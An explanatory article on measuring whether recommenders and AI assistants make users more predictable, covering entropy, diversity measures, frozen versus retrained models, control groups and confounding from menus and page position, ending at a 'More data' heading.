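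The 2026 paper compared its estimates with the best of 18 recommendation models on 11 public datasets, including music playlists, film ratings and grocery purchases. A model succeeded if the user's next item was among its top 20 suggestions. Ranking the datasets by the new estimate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the models' success (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.86 for the Fano ceiling), so the estimate is a good guide to which datasets are easier to predict. Its numerical values are harder to interpret, because the proof is about a single guess and the test allowed 20. On three of the datasets, the best model's first suggestion was never right.

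The floor can also be extremely low. If a user repeats the last item half the time and otherwise picks at random from 10,000 items, the best guess is right half the time, but the entropy is 7.6 bits and the floor is only 0.5 per cent. The paper's estimator nevertheless tracked simulated users of this kind closely, probably because its algorithm uses sample entropy instead of the entropy in the proof. Sample entropy measures how often two matching stretches of a record go on matching for one more step.

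Xu and colleagues suggest computing their estimate for successive time windows, to see whether users are becoming harder or easier to predict. The estimate doesn't depend on N, which is an advantage here, but a rise in the floor doesn't guarantee that accuracy has risen. Suppose the listener gives up folk and plays pop 40 per cent of the time, rock 40 per cent and jazz 20 per cent. His entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.52 bits and the floor rises from 0.28 to 0.35, yet the best guess is still right 40 per cent of the time. It is safer to report the entropy itself. The log loss of a forecaster who knew his shares would also fall by 0.33 bits.

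### Measures of diversity

Studies of recommenders and chatbots report diversity more often than entropy rate. Whether someone with narrower tastes is easier to predict depends on the measure, though people tend to assume so.

**Topic entropy** is the Shannon entropy of a person's shares across topics. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of topics, which is 3.6 for the listener with four genres. Topic entropy is directly linked to predictability because it equals the log loss of the best forecaster who knows only the person's shares. The entropy rate can't exceed topic entropy, since knowing the past can't increase uncertainty on average, but the two can move in opposite directions. If the person who rotated through four topics starts tossing a coin between A and B, his choices become less diverse, with topic entropy falling from 2 bits to 1, but also less predictable,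 with the entropy rate rising from 0 bits to 1.

Topic entropy computed for everyone together does not measure how predictable each person is. When the ten friends with the shared playlist go from one genre each to an even mix of ten, the entropy of each friend's listening rises from zero to 3.32 bits. The entropy of their pooled listening stays at 3.32 bits, because the ten genres have equal shares of the total before and after. The pooled entropy minus the average individual entropy is more informative, since it measures how much knowing who is choosing helps a forecaster. For the friends, this difference falls from 3.32 bits to zero.

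**Average embedding distance** treats some items as more different than others. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an item, and similar items get similar lists. Researchers take every pair of items in a collection, compute a distance such as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and average the results. The measure doesn't use probabilities and ignores order, so it has no fixed relation to predictability. For example, someone who strictly alternates between opera and boxing videos has a large average distance and an entropy rate of zero, while someone who picks at random from ten similar jazz albums has a small average distance and an entropy rate of 3.32 bits. If researchers instead compute the distances between different people's items, the average measures how alike the people are.

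**Distinctiveness** is high when a person chooses things that few others choose. The usual measure is some form of inverse popularity. Xu and colleagues (2026), who call it novelty, take the negative logarithm of each item's share of all users' choices and average this over the items in a person's history. In base 2, an item that received one in ten of all choices scores 3.3 bits, and an item that received one in a thousand scores 10.

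This average is also the log loss of a forecaster who knows nothing about the person and gives each item a probability equal to its popularity. When someone's distinctiveness falls, they have become more predictable to that forecaster, because their choices are now closer to everyone else's. They have not necessarily become more predictable from their own history. A man who plays the same obscure album every night is as distinctive as anyone could be, but a model that has seen last week's listening can predict his choices perfectly. If the album becomes a hit, his distinctiveness falls even though his listening hasn't changed.

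Within each dataset, Xu and colleagues split the users into those who preferred popular items and those who preferred less popular ones. The users with popular tastes were generally more predictable, both by the entropy estimate and by how well the best model predicted their choices. The researchers suggest that people who choose rarer items explore more. Another, simpler explanation for the models' results is that rare items give them fewer examples to learn from. The comparison is between people at one time, so it doesn't show that a person whose taste becomes more popular also becomes more predictable.

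**Lineage diversity** suits conversations, which have no catalogue of items. Researchers first arrange the concepts in the text in a tree, from general to specific, so that "apple" and "pear" sit under "fruit", and "fruit" under "food". Two concepts are close if their branches meet low in the tree, and distant if they meet only at the root, as "apple" and "income tax" might. A collection is more diverse if its concepts typically meet higher up. Topic entropy doesn't measure these distances, so it is 1 bit whether someone talks equally about apples and pears or equally about apples and income tax.

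Lineage diversity ignores the order of messages and makes no forecast, so, like embedding distance, it measures breadth rather than predictability. Researchers can apply it to one person's messages, but if they apply it to the pooled messages of thousands of people, a fall shows only that the pool as a whole is less varied. Each person's messages might still be unpredictable within that narrower range.

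Of these measures, only the topic entropy of one person's choices measures the prediction loss of a forecaster who knows that person. Distinctiveness measures the loss of a forecaster who knows only the crowd. Embedding distance and lineage diversity measure how varied one person's choices are or how similar a group's choices are, depending on whose choices are included.

### Rules for comparing two dates

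The records should contain the same number of choices, for example the first 500 after each date, rather than cover a calendar month each. If a service gets somebody to watch twice as many videos, a month's record doubles in length, and the Lempel-Ziv estimate for a fairly regular viewer falls even if her habits are the same. The choices have to be consecutive, because a random sample would destroy the order that the estimator uses.

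Setting a minimum length doesn't solve the problem either. Kulshrestha and colleagues required at least 100 visits because, at that length, one more visit changed the ceiling by only 0.006 on average, but changes that small can still add up over the next few hundred visits. A useful check is to shuffle the record and run the estimator again. Shuffling removes every pattern in the order, so the result should match the ordinary entropy of the person's shares, and any gap gives a rough idea of the bias at that length.

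Researchers should use the same set of categories at both dates, because changing the categories can change the entropy. Suppose a viewer watches sport 80 per cent of the time and news 20 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the platform then splits sport into five separate sports, which she watches equally, her entropy rises to 2.58 bits with no change in what she watches. Categories also affect predictability ceilings. In the German browsing data, ceilings were lowest for individual pages, higher for sites and highest for broad categories such as news or shopping. Researchers should also keep the same embedding model, concept tree and table of popularities for the other measures, and the same value of N if they report a Fano ceiling.

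The time resolution also has to stay fixed. Longer time steps lower the predictability ceiling, whereas broader categories raise it. In one study of GPS records, covered in the review by Xu and colleagues, merging small areas into larger ones raised the ceiling from about 0.90 to 0.93, while sampling every 90 minutes instead of every five lowered it. The browsing ceilings also fell as the time step grew from 15 seconds to 15 minutes. So if a platform starts logging activity by the second, its users will appear more predictable. Counting only moves to something different removes most of this effect, but it also removes any real change in how long people stay.

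## What does a frozen model of the user reveal over time?

A recommender's predictions can improve because its model gets better or because people's choices get easier to predict. Researchers train a frozen model once and never update it, so it can't get better. If its score changes while the same people are choosing from the same menu, their choices have changed. Entropy also depends only on the choices, but it doesn't show whether they moved towards or away from what a system was already forecasting. A frozen model can show this because its forecasts stay the same.

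### Running the test

Suppose researchers want to know what a year with a music app does to its listeners.

1. They collect each listener's choices from before the app, or from the first weeks with it, and keep some of them out of training.
2. They train a model on the rest and save it. This is the frozen model, and its log loss on the held-out choices is the starting score.
3. Every three months, they offer the same listeners the same menu and score the frozen model on the new choices.
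4. Each time, they also train a new model of the same kind on the listeners' latest choices and score it on the same test. This retrained model learns from the same number of choices every time, because more data would improve its score by itself.
5. They do the same for a control group that doesn't use the app.

The model has to be trained and frozen early in a person's use of the app. A model trained after a year of use would learn from choices that the app may already have changed, so it could not be used to detect that change.

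*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) arranges results of this kind in a grid called a temporal drift matrix. Each row gives the scores of one model, frozen after training on data up to a certain date, and each column is a test period. The diagonal, where the training cutoff and the test period coincide, gives the scores of a model retrained for each period. Filling in the whole grid takes more work than testing a single frozen model, but it shows whether the result depends on when the model was frozen.

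The frozen test also corresponds to the steering term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's equation. Both compare one model's loss on two sets of data. In the coin example, the model forecasts a 70 per cent click rate, and its loss falls from 0.88 to 0.82 bits once its deployment has raised the rate to 75 per cent. In practice, data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, and a frozen score includes the effects of those changes.

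### Frozen weights with a growing history

A model usually predicts a person's next choice from its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the person's history, which the system feeds in for each prediction. Researchers can freeze only the weights or freeze the history too.

Freezing the user's history as well as the model's weights changes what the test measures. Suppose a listener turns from pop to folk. If the weights are frozen but the history is kept up to date, the model receives a run of folk songs and begins to predict folk, because people in its training data tended to repeat their recent choices. Its loss may hardly change. This version tests whether the old rules for predicting a person's next choice from their past still work. If the history is frozen too, the model keeps predicting pop and its loss rises, because the listener no longer chooses what their old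 record implied.

In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of staleness in a model that improves predictions of clicks on search advertisements at the Russian technology company Yandex. The gain in prediction fell by 0.38 percentage points when the stored summary of each user's history was five days old, and by 3.40 points when the model's weights were six months old. They conclude that regular retraining is much more important than refreshing the summaries, but the weights were left to age for much longer. Per day, the gain fell by about 0.08 points with old histories and about 0.02 with old weights.

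Other work suggests that a model loses some accuracy when the user's history is frozen but keeps most of its skill. *ChronicleRec* (2026) used KuaiRand, a public dataset of short-video viewing, and hid users' most recent actions from a model. The score was the chance, averaged over users, that the model ranked a video the user responded to above one they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Hiding the latest 1,000 actions lowered the score from 0.558 to 0.550, a loss of about a seventh of the model's margin over guessing. Hiding only the latest 100 caused more than half of that drop.

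*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) found that recent history improves predictions most for people whose behaviour has changed most. Giving a frozen model a growing history therefore conceals change most in the users who have changed most. Researchers who want to detect this change should freeze the history too, or report results with both a frozen and a growing history.

### What the loss consists of

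Log loss has two parts, and a frozen model responds to both. Write pᵢ for the probability that the user now chooses option i, and qᵢ for the probability that the model gives to it. The average loss is

L = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Since log₂ qᵢ equals log₂ pᵢ − log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), this is the same as

L = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum is the entropy of the user's choices. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the choices from the model, which is zero when the forecasts match the choices exactly and positive otherwise. So

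log loss = entropy + divergence

If the forecasts depend on the user's history, the equation holds separately for each possible history, and the overall loss is the average.

A frozen model's loss changes when either the entropy of the user's choices or their divergence from the model's forecasts changes. An ideal retrained model matches the user's current choices, so its divergence is zero and its loss equals the entropy. The frozen loss minus the retrained loss at any date therefore estimates how far the user is from the frozen forecasts. The definition of induced predictability uses the retrained loss rather than the frozen loss, which belongs to one particular member of the model family.

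Suppose a listener plays pop 40 per cent of the time, rock 30 per cent, jazz 20 per cent and folk 10 per cent, and a frozen model forecasts exactly these shares. Because the forecasts never change, each genre has a fixed loss per play: 1.32 bits for pop, 1.74 for rock, 2.32 for jazz and 3.32 for folk. The frozen loss is the average of these losses over everything he plays, which is 1.85 bits at the start.

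Suppose he comes to play pop 70 per cent of the time and each of the other genres 10 per cent. The frozen loss falls to 1.66 bits because he now plays more of the genre to which the frozen model gives the highest probability. The retrained loss falls further, to 1.36 bits, because the new model also reflects how strongly he now prefers pop.

Suppose instead that folk becomes his favourite, at 70 per cent, with 10 per cent for each of the other genres. His choices have narrowed just as much, and the retrained loss again falls to 1.36 bits. But the frozen model gave folk the lowest probability of any genre, so the frozen loss rises to 2.86 bits. Anyone who looked only at the frozen loss would think he had become much less predictable.

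The frozen model's loss can also fall when a user's tastes have not narrowed. Suppose an app knows nothing about a new listener, so it uses what is popular to forecast 70 per cent pop and 10 per cent each for rock, jazz and folk. Her actual shares are 10 per cent pop, 20 per cent rock, 30 per cent jazz and 40 per cent folk, so the loss is 3.04 bits. A year later her shares are 40 per cent pop, 30 per cent rock, 20 per cent jazz and 10 per cent folk. The frozen model's loss has fallen to 2.20 bits, but her entropy is unchanged because the same four shares now belong to different genres. She has moved towards the app's forecast but is no easier to predict for a model that knows her current tastes.

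| What the listener does | Entropy (ideal retrained loss) | Divergence | Frozen loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows onto pop, which the model favoured | 1.85 → 1.36 | 0 → 0.31 | 1.85 → 1.66 |
| Narrows onto folk, which the model thought unlikely | 1.85 → 1.36 | 0 → 1.51 | 1.85 → 2.86 |
| Moves towards the model's forecast without narrowing | 1.85 → 1.85 | 1.19 → 0.35 | 3.04 → 2.20 |

(Some sums are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

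The listener could move towards the app's forecast only because the model was wrong about her at first. If a frozen model fits someone perfectly, its divergence is already zero and can't fall. To find out whether people are coming to resemble a system's guesses about them, researchers should therefore freeze the system's own early model, or one trained on other people, as well as a model fitted closely to each user.

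A single listener's record is rarely long enough to measure this change reliably. Suppose the man who narrowed onto pop made 100 independent choices before the change and 100 after it. The difference between the two frozen losses would have a standard error of about 0.09 bits, and the real fall is only twice that. Averaging over many people reduces the noise, but it can also cancel out opposite changes, so it helps to report the spread of individual results too.

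### Reading the two scores together

| Frozen loss | Retrained loss | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Choices narrowed onto options that the frozen model already favoured |
| Rises | Falls | Choices narrowed onto options that it thought unlikely |
| Falls | Steady | Choices moved towards the frozen forecasts without narrowing |
| Rises | Steady | Tastes changed but are as hard to predict as before |
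| Falls | Rises | Choices broadened while moving towards the frozen forecasts |
| Rises | Rises | Choices broadened |
| Steady | Steady | No visible change |

Russell's claim fits best with a fall in the retrained model's loss, regardless of how the frozen model's loss changes, because a system that keeps updating its model can benefit as easily from a user whose listening narrows to folk as from one whose listening narrows to pop.

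The trend in both losses matters, not just the gap between them at the end. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is still the best model for the data its own use produces. One can check this by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better. In the coin example, retraining settles near a click rate of 76.7 per cent. From then on the deployed and refitted models agree, so the check would not detect that the group's rate had risen from 70 per cent.

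The table also holds only if the retrained model has caught up with the user. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes profiling algorithms by how well they retain old patterns when retrained and how quickly they adapt to new ones. An algorithm that strongly retains old patterns will lag behind a changed user, and so will one that keeps all its old data, as the models in Holzinger and Colletti's grid do. If a model of the listener who turned to folk learns from equal numbers of his old and new choices, it will forecast 25 per cent pop, 20 per cent rock, 15 per cent jazz and 40 per cent folk. Its loss will be 1.63 bits, but the true entropy is 1.36 bits, so the model would register less than half of the narrowing. Training from scratch on a recent window of data avoids the problem.

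Some common scores are poor substitutes for log loss here. Advertising engineers often use normalized entropy, which divides the log loss by the entropy of the overall click rate. This is sensible for comparing models, because if the click rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.14 bits, and the raw loss would rise even if the model predicted just as well. But the division can also remove the effect the test is meant to detect. Suppose a retrained model uses only the listener's overall shares. Its loss equals their entropy both before and after he narrows onto pop, so the ratio is 1 both times, even though his choices have become much easier to predict.

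### Why frozen models usually get worse

A frozen model gives high probabilities to whatever people chose during its training period, so it will give low probabilities to most new interests. Its training data also contains nothing about songs or products that came out later. For both reasons, its score normally declines.

*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders*, a 2026 study of Spotify listening data, followed this decline for three years. The researchers trained a model on the music and podcast histories of roughly 10,000 people up to January 2022, then stopped updating it. One of their scores, NDCG@10, rises when the next thing a person plays is among the model's top ten suggestions, and rises more the higher it ranks. The score fell to 97 per cent of its starting level after a week, 92 per cent after a month, 88 per cent after a year and 69 per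 cent after three years.

The study lists seasons, changes of routine, new releases and changing tastes as possible causes of the decline, but the figures don't separate their effects. A version that kept training on all the new data did better than the frozen one, so at least part of the decline came from the model being out of date. The results therefore don't show that the listeners had become harder to predict.

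In advertising, the decline is measurable within days. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov et al., 2026) describes a click-prediction model for a large advertising system. The researchers froze the model's weights but kept users' histories up to date, then tested it up to four days later. Its advantage over the production system, measured in normalized entropy, shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate, the 0.81 per cent advantage in their main comparison would last about 16 days, though they did not test it for that long. They now update the deployed model daily.

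Even whether a frozen model seems to get better or worse can depend on the score. *SAGE-PAIR* (2026) tested frozen recommendation models on data from one day later. Log loss rose by 0.026, so their predictions had got worse, but NDCG@10 rose by 0.003, which looks like a slight improvement. The set of items to rank and the share of clicks had both changed overnight. Fewer than half of the second day's users also appeared on the first day, so neither score measures change in individual users.

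How fast a frozen model loses accuracy depends on the model as well as the data. Holzinger and Colletti trained several kinds of network to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. Networks that read the words in order had the lowest error on reviews from their own period, but their error grew the most on later reviews. A simpler network that ignored word order had a higher error at first, but it grew less. When networks were trained to tell male from female students in a century of American school portraits, the accuracy of the best ones fell from about 93 to 79 per cent, and that of a very simple one fell from 69 to 62. Two research teams that froze different models could therefore report very different amounts of change in the same users.

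Events in people's own lives account for some of the decline. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about everyday preferences and planned events, such as a new experience in the next two weeks. Before and after each event, participants rated six preferences that they thought it might affect. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A model frozen before such an event would be wrong about those preferences afterwards, whatever apps the person was using.

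### Comparing with people who don't use the system

A change in a frozen model's score doesn't show what caused it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes performative drift, caused by a deployed model's predictions, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes. The paper points out that ordinary drift detectors, which engineers use to notice changes in data, can't tell the two apart.

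A control group supplies the missing comparison. Suppose a frozen model guesses the right genre 40 per cent of the time at the start, both for people who are about to use an app and for similar people who aren't. A year later it is right 34 per cent of the time in the control group and 38 per cent of the time among the app's users. Its accuracy has fallen in both groups, but the induced part is

(38 − 40) − (34 − 40) = +4 percentage points

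The app made its users more predictable to this model, because the model's accuracy would have fallen to 34 per cent without the app. A researcher with no control group would see only a fall of two points and conclude the opposite. The calculation works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the app, which depends on how researchers form the groups.

Those four points could mean that users moved towards the model's forecasts, or that users stayed as they were while everyone else changed. Suppose app users keep the original shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, while the control group drifts to 10, 20, 30 and 40. The frozen loss is then 1.85 bits among users and 2.50 in the control group, a difference of 0.66 bits. But a retrained model would have a loss of 1.85 bits in both groups. In this example, the app has kept people's tastes from changing, perhaps by repeatedly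 offering them the same things, but has not made them easier to predict for a company that updates its models. To distinguish these cases, researchers also need a retrained score for the control group.

### Language models as predictors

When people talk to an assistant or write text, there may be no fixed list of items to choose from, and each person may make too few choices to train a separate model on. Researchers can instead use a language model, either by measuring how well it predicts a person's words or by giving it the person's history and having it predict what they will do next.

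*Voice Under Revision*, a 2026 paper, used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as a fixed predictor of personal narratives before and after other models rewrote them. It reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Rewriting by GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7, or from about 4.5 to 4.1 bits per token. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it less. The rewriting made the text more predictable without changing the people who wrote it. Detecting a change in the writers would require scoring their unaided writing before and after months of using an assistant.

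A fixed language model's scores can also vary with the date of the text. *Dreams Are More "Predictable" Than You Think* (2023) applied GPT-2 to dream reports collected over several decades and found that more recent ones were slightly easier to predict (a correlation of −0.17 between year and perplexity). This may be because GPT-2 learned mostly from recent writing. Scoring text from a control group over the same years would remove much of this effect.

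A chatbot on a company's website may change over time. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. The answers were fairly stable overall, but three changes in the services shifted them with little or no sign in the interface. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gave a different training cutoff date on six days, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. Answers also varied more between days than within a day, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the questions daily. Researchers running a frozen test should therefore download a model's weights, keep their own copy and never alter the prompt.

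Language models can forecast individuals quite well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews attempts to build "digital twins", models that answer as a specific person would. In one project, twins based on interviews and surveys reproduced people's survey answers 86 per cent as consistently as the people themselves did when asked again. In another, twins were right 71.7 per cent of the time, about 88 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that people did so about 82 per cent of the time. If an assistant led people to answer more consistently, the twins' accuracy could rise even if the twins had not improved.

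A language model can rely on outdated information about someone even when it has the full record. For the main part of their study, Li and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed after a life event. The users mentioned the event in conversation but didn't state the new preference. All 25 language models tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers, and the best model was right 52.8 per cent of the time. The questions were hard by design, because the researchers kept only those that five models got wrong without the history. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 percentage points. A language model with a growing history may therefore behave partly like a frozen model, though it is hard to know in advance how much.

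A frozen model may also miss how people respond to an AI system, which is a more serious problem for this purpose. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 students at a Chinese university who each played a six-round game with five AI agents. In every round, the student could talk with the agent, and then both chose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each of them 2 points, while defecting against a cooperator earned 3 and left the other with nothing. The agents were all GPT-4o with different instructions, such as to be extremely agreeable or extremely extraverted. Eight other language models then predicted each student's decisions from the student's earlier decisions and the dialogue.

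In the games used for the predictions, students cooperated in 70.6 per cent of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5 per cent with the extraverted one. The predicted rates were 64.5 and 63.1 per cent. The students' behaviour therefore differed by 16 percentage points and the predictions by only 1.4, although the models' input included the agents' earlier words and decisions. Averaged over all five agents, the predictions were off by only 0.1 points, so these errors were not visible in the overall figure.

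If a company used such predictions in place of real users to test whether a new assistant changes behaviour, it could miss a large effect. Scoring predictions against what people actually do is safer, but the score has to respond to the change. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models ranked rounds of cooperation above rounds of defection, and detected no difference between agents. Log loss would have shown a difference, since a forecaster who gave a 64 per cent chance of cooperation in every round would have had a loss of 0.89 bits with the agreeable agent and 1.02 with the extraverted one.

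The study compares agents with one another rather than over time, and the sample is small, so it doesn't show how often language models would miss a gradual change in users. It does suggest first testing a predictor on a behavioural difference of known size.

The models' errors also had a pattern that could distort a comparison over time. The models relied heavily on what students said they would do. When a student had announced a decision, the models were right 95 per cent of the time if the student kept to it and 17 per cent of the time if not. Students kept to about 73 per cent of these decisions, which gives an overall accuracy of 74 per cent. If an assistant led people to break 85 per cent of their announced decisions, a retrained model could learn to expect this and predict them more accurately than before. But the original models' overall accuracy would fall to 29 per cent if their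 accuracy on kept and broken decisions stayed the same.

Better inputs corrected part of this error. Students sometimes announced a decision they had not yet made in that game. They followed through on 40 per cent of these statements, but the models forecast 69 per cent on average. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the average forecast fell to 40 per cent.

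## Which apparent rises are produced by the measurement itself?

A predictor's score can improve even when no user has changed. The service may have offered choices that were easier to predict, or the people who were hardest to predict may have left. Researchers can correct for most of these effects, but often only if they plan for them before collecting the data. A rise caused by habit formation reflects a real change in the user, so it is not a measurement effect.

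### Menus

In the logit model, a simple, standard model of choice, each option has a fixed weight for a given person. The chance that she picks an option is its weight divided by the total weight of everything on the menu. Suppose a viewer gives a quiz show a weight of 8. If the app offers it with two documentaries of weight 1 each, she picks the quiz 80 per cent of the time. If the app offers it with a drama of weight 8 and a comedy of weight 4, she picks the quiz only 40 per cent of the time. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.92 bits on the first menu and 1.52 on the second. An app that learns to build the first kind of menu will seem to have made her more predictable, although her weights have not changed.

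Recommenders can also make choices harder to forecast, by filling the screen with things a person likes. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, found signs of this in bookings on the travel site Expedia. They estimated how likely the site was to show each traveller a given list of hotels, then gave more weight to bookings from unlikely lists, so that the data resembled choices from random lists. The models' log loss was about 6 per cent lower, and price mattered much less. Their explanation for the price effect is that travellers take the cheapest hotel when everything on the list suits them, whereas a random list would include cheap hotels they don't want. They had no bookings from random lists to check this against.

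The menu can also be evidence of who is choosing. In an example from the same paper, a quarter of customers are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25 per cent of the time, and the rest are dog people, who do so 75 per cent of the time. Nobody wants a fish. If everyone had the same menu, 62.5 per cent would pick the dog, whether or not the menu included a fish. Suppose instead that the shop offers a fish to three-quarters of the dog people and only a quarter of the cat people. Customers then pick the dog 70 per cent of the time from menus with a fish and 50 per cent of the time from menus without one. A model that can't tell the two groups apart can still use the presence of a fish to predict the choice, which lowers its log loss from 0.95 to 0.93 bits.

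Testing on held-out choices doesn't solve the problem, because those choices come from the same kind of menu. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated people with varied tastes and made the menus fit those tastes more and more closely. For three of their four models, predictions of held-out choices from these menus improved, while predictions of choices from random menus got worse. The exception was a model that had the same structure as the simulated people and also had information about their tastes.

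### Position on the page

People are more likely to click on what they see first. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) assumed that the pull of an option's position is proportional to n^(−0.8), where n is its rank, which is close to what researchers have observed in real clicks. Their simulated users pick the option with the highest product of pull and appeal, so the second option is chosen over the first only if it is at least 1.74 times as appealing, and the tenth only if it is at least 6.3 times as appealing.

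Consider a reader who slightly prefers politics to sport but always clicks on the story listed first. While her news app lists one story of each kind in random order, a forecaster who doesn't know the order is right half the time. When the app starts putting sport first every day, she clicks on sport every time and becomes perfectly predictable. Her record then suggests a strong taste for sport, though she still prefers politics. Researchers can detect this by recording each story's position and shuffling the order on a small share of visits.

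### Data gathered under recommendations

Chaney and colleagues describe a broader problem they call algorithmic confounding. Engineers train and test recommenders on records of what people chose, but an earlier recommender has already influenced those choices.

The simulated service had 100 users and added ten new items at every step. Each user had fixed tastes and a good but imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy each item. At each step, they consumed one item, never the same one twice. The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or matrix factorization. They compared these with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew everyone's tastes. In one version, the recommenders trained once, halfway through 100 steps. In the other, they retrained at every step after the first ten. The results are averages over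 ten runs.

To see how confounding affects evaluation, the researchers ran identical communities under two of the recommenders, one based on friends and the other on matrix factorization. They then hid a fifth of the choices in each set of records and tested both recommenders on the hidden choices. Each did better on the records it had helped to create, so matrix factorization scored higher on its own records even though users got more enjoyment from the friend-based recommender.

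A company that tests a model on its own logs can get an inflated score, because the logs partly reflect what its recommender chose to show. If the inflation were constant, it would cancel out when comparing two dates, but it can grow. If most viewing on a new service starts with a search and most viewing three years later starts with a recommendation, the later logs will contain much more of the recommender's pattern.

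The simulation also showed that users' behaviour can converge while their tastes stay fixed. Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between two users as the number of items both had consumed, divided by the number either had consumed. When the recommenders retrained repeatedly, similar users overlapped more than they did under ideal recommendations, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. When the recommenders trained only once, the excess was small and soon faded. Someone who saw only the logs might wrongly conclude that tastes had converged. This homogenization doesn't show that each user became easier to forecast, though.

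Ten runs of a simulation with 100 users are limited evidence, but the pattern held up when *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran 400 trials for each recommender. The figures differed somewhat, but repeated training again made behaviour much more alike than a single round did.

Later researchers looked for confounding in real data, especially from MovieLens, a research site that recommends films and publishes its users' ratings. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) compared two models on these ratings. One model had the higher ranking score overall, 0.373 against 0.369, but the lower score on 99 per cent of the ratings. Its lead came from the other 1 per cent, which concerned a few films that the researchers estimated the site had shown unusually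 often.

Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, found that models trained on the site's data can learn how it presents films as well as how its users behave. People on MovieLens rate films they have already seen, mostly from lists that the site recommends, and about half of them finish all their ratings in one day. The order of the ratings is therefore poor evidence of when they watched the films. Yet when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's ratings in the training data, three models designed to learn from sequences included the user's last-rated film in their top ten guesses 42 to 52 per cent less often. These models had apparently learned, in large part, the order in which the site presents films. If MovieLens made that order more regular, its users would look more predictable.

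### Probe choices

The best remedy for all of these menu effects is to test people outside the feed, with a few probe choices from menus the recommender didn't influence. Everyone can get the same menus, or a computer can draw the options at random from a fixed pool and shuffle their positions. If a model predicts people's probe choices better after a year, easier menus can't be the reason.

Two well-known datasets include ratings of randomly selected items. Yahoo! asked 5,400 users of its music service to rate ten random songs each, in addition to the ratings they had given during normal use. In a simulated coat shop, 290 people each rated 24 coats they chose themselves and 16 random ones. To measure change, researchers would have to repeat such tests with the same people.

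Jadidinejad and colleagues used the random ratings to check a method that needs only the ordinary ratings. They ranked 104 recommendation models by their scores on the random items, then tried to recover that ranking by grouping the ordinary ratings according to how likely the system was to have displayed the item. The correlation with the random-item ranking was higher than under standard evaluation, by 14 per cent for Yahoo! and 40 per cent for the coats. This is useful for old logs that have no probe choices, but it only improves the ranking of models, and a claim about predictability needs the score itself to be right.

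Researchers shouldn't repeat the same menu, because people react to the repetition. In *Temporal Diversity in Recommender Systems*, Lathia, Hailes and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate film recommendations for five simulated weeks in a single survey. One version recommended the same ten box-office hits every week, and its average rating fell from 2.9 to 2.3 stars. In another version, about seven of the ten films changed each week, and ratings stayed at around 3.1. The first group's opinion of the films had presumably not changed in one sitting, and some complained that the recommender wasn't working. It is safer to draw new options each time, from the same pool and by the same rule.

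### Changes to the service and the season

A redesign can make users seem more predictable by changing what counts as a choice. If a video app introduces autoplay, its logs may record the next clip as one that the viewer picked, and the company can forecast it perfectly because its own software selected it. Purchases that an AI agent makes for its user cause the same problem. Logs should record who or what started each action, and the probe choices should keep the old interface.

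Changes to the catalogue can also affect how predictable users appear. If a man divides his evenings equally between two series and the service loses the rights to one, he may watch the other every night. His viewing becomes easy to forecast, but he would go back to his old pattern if the missing series returned. A growing catalogue usually has the opposite effect. MovieLens introduced a new design and recommendation engine in November 2014, so Fan and colleagues used only ratings from the next four years. The accuracy of their seven models still generally declined from 2015 to 2018, which they attribute to the larger number of films. Each year's data covered different users, so the decline can't show that individuals had become harder to predict.

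Restricting the probe menus to items available at both dates removes the direct effect of changes in the catalogue, but not every indirect effect. As Koren points out in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, the popularity of products keeps changing as new ones appear, customers' tastes also change, and many of these shifts influence one another. For example, an old film may gain viewers because a sequel has come out.

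Seasonal habits can raise measured predictability within weeks. Someone who normally plays all kinds of music may play almost nothing but carols in December, so a comparison between September and December would make her look much more predictable. Comparing the same month in two years avoids this problem, except with events that don't happen every year, such as the football World Cup. For those, researchers need a control group that lived through the same event without using the system.

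### More data

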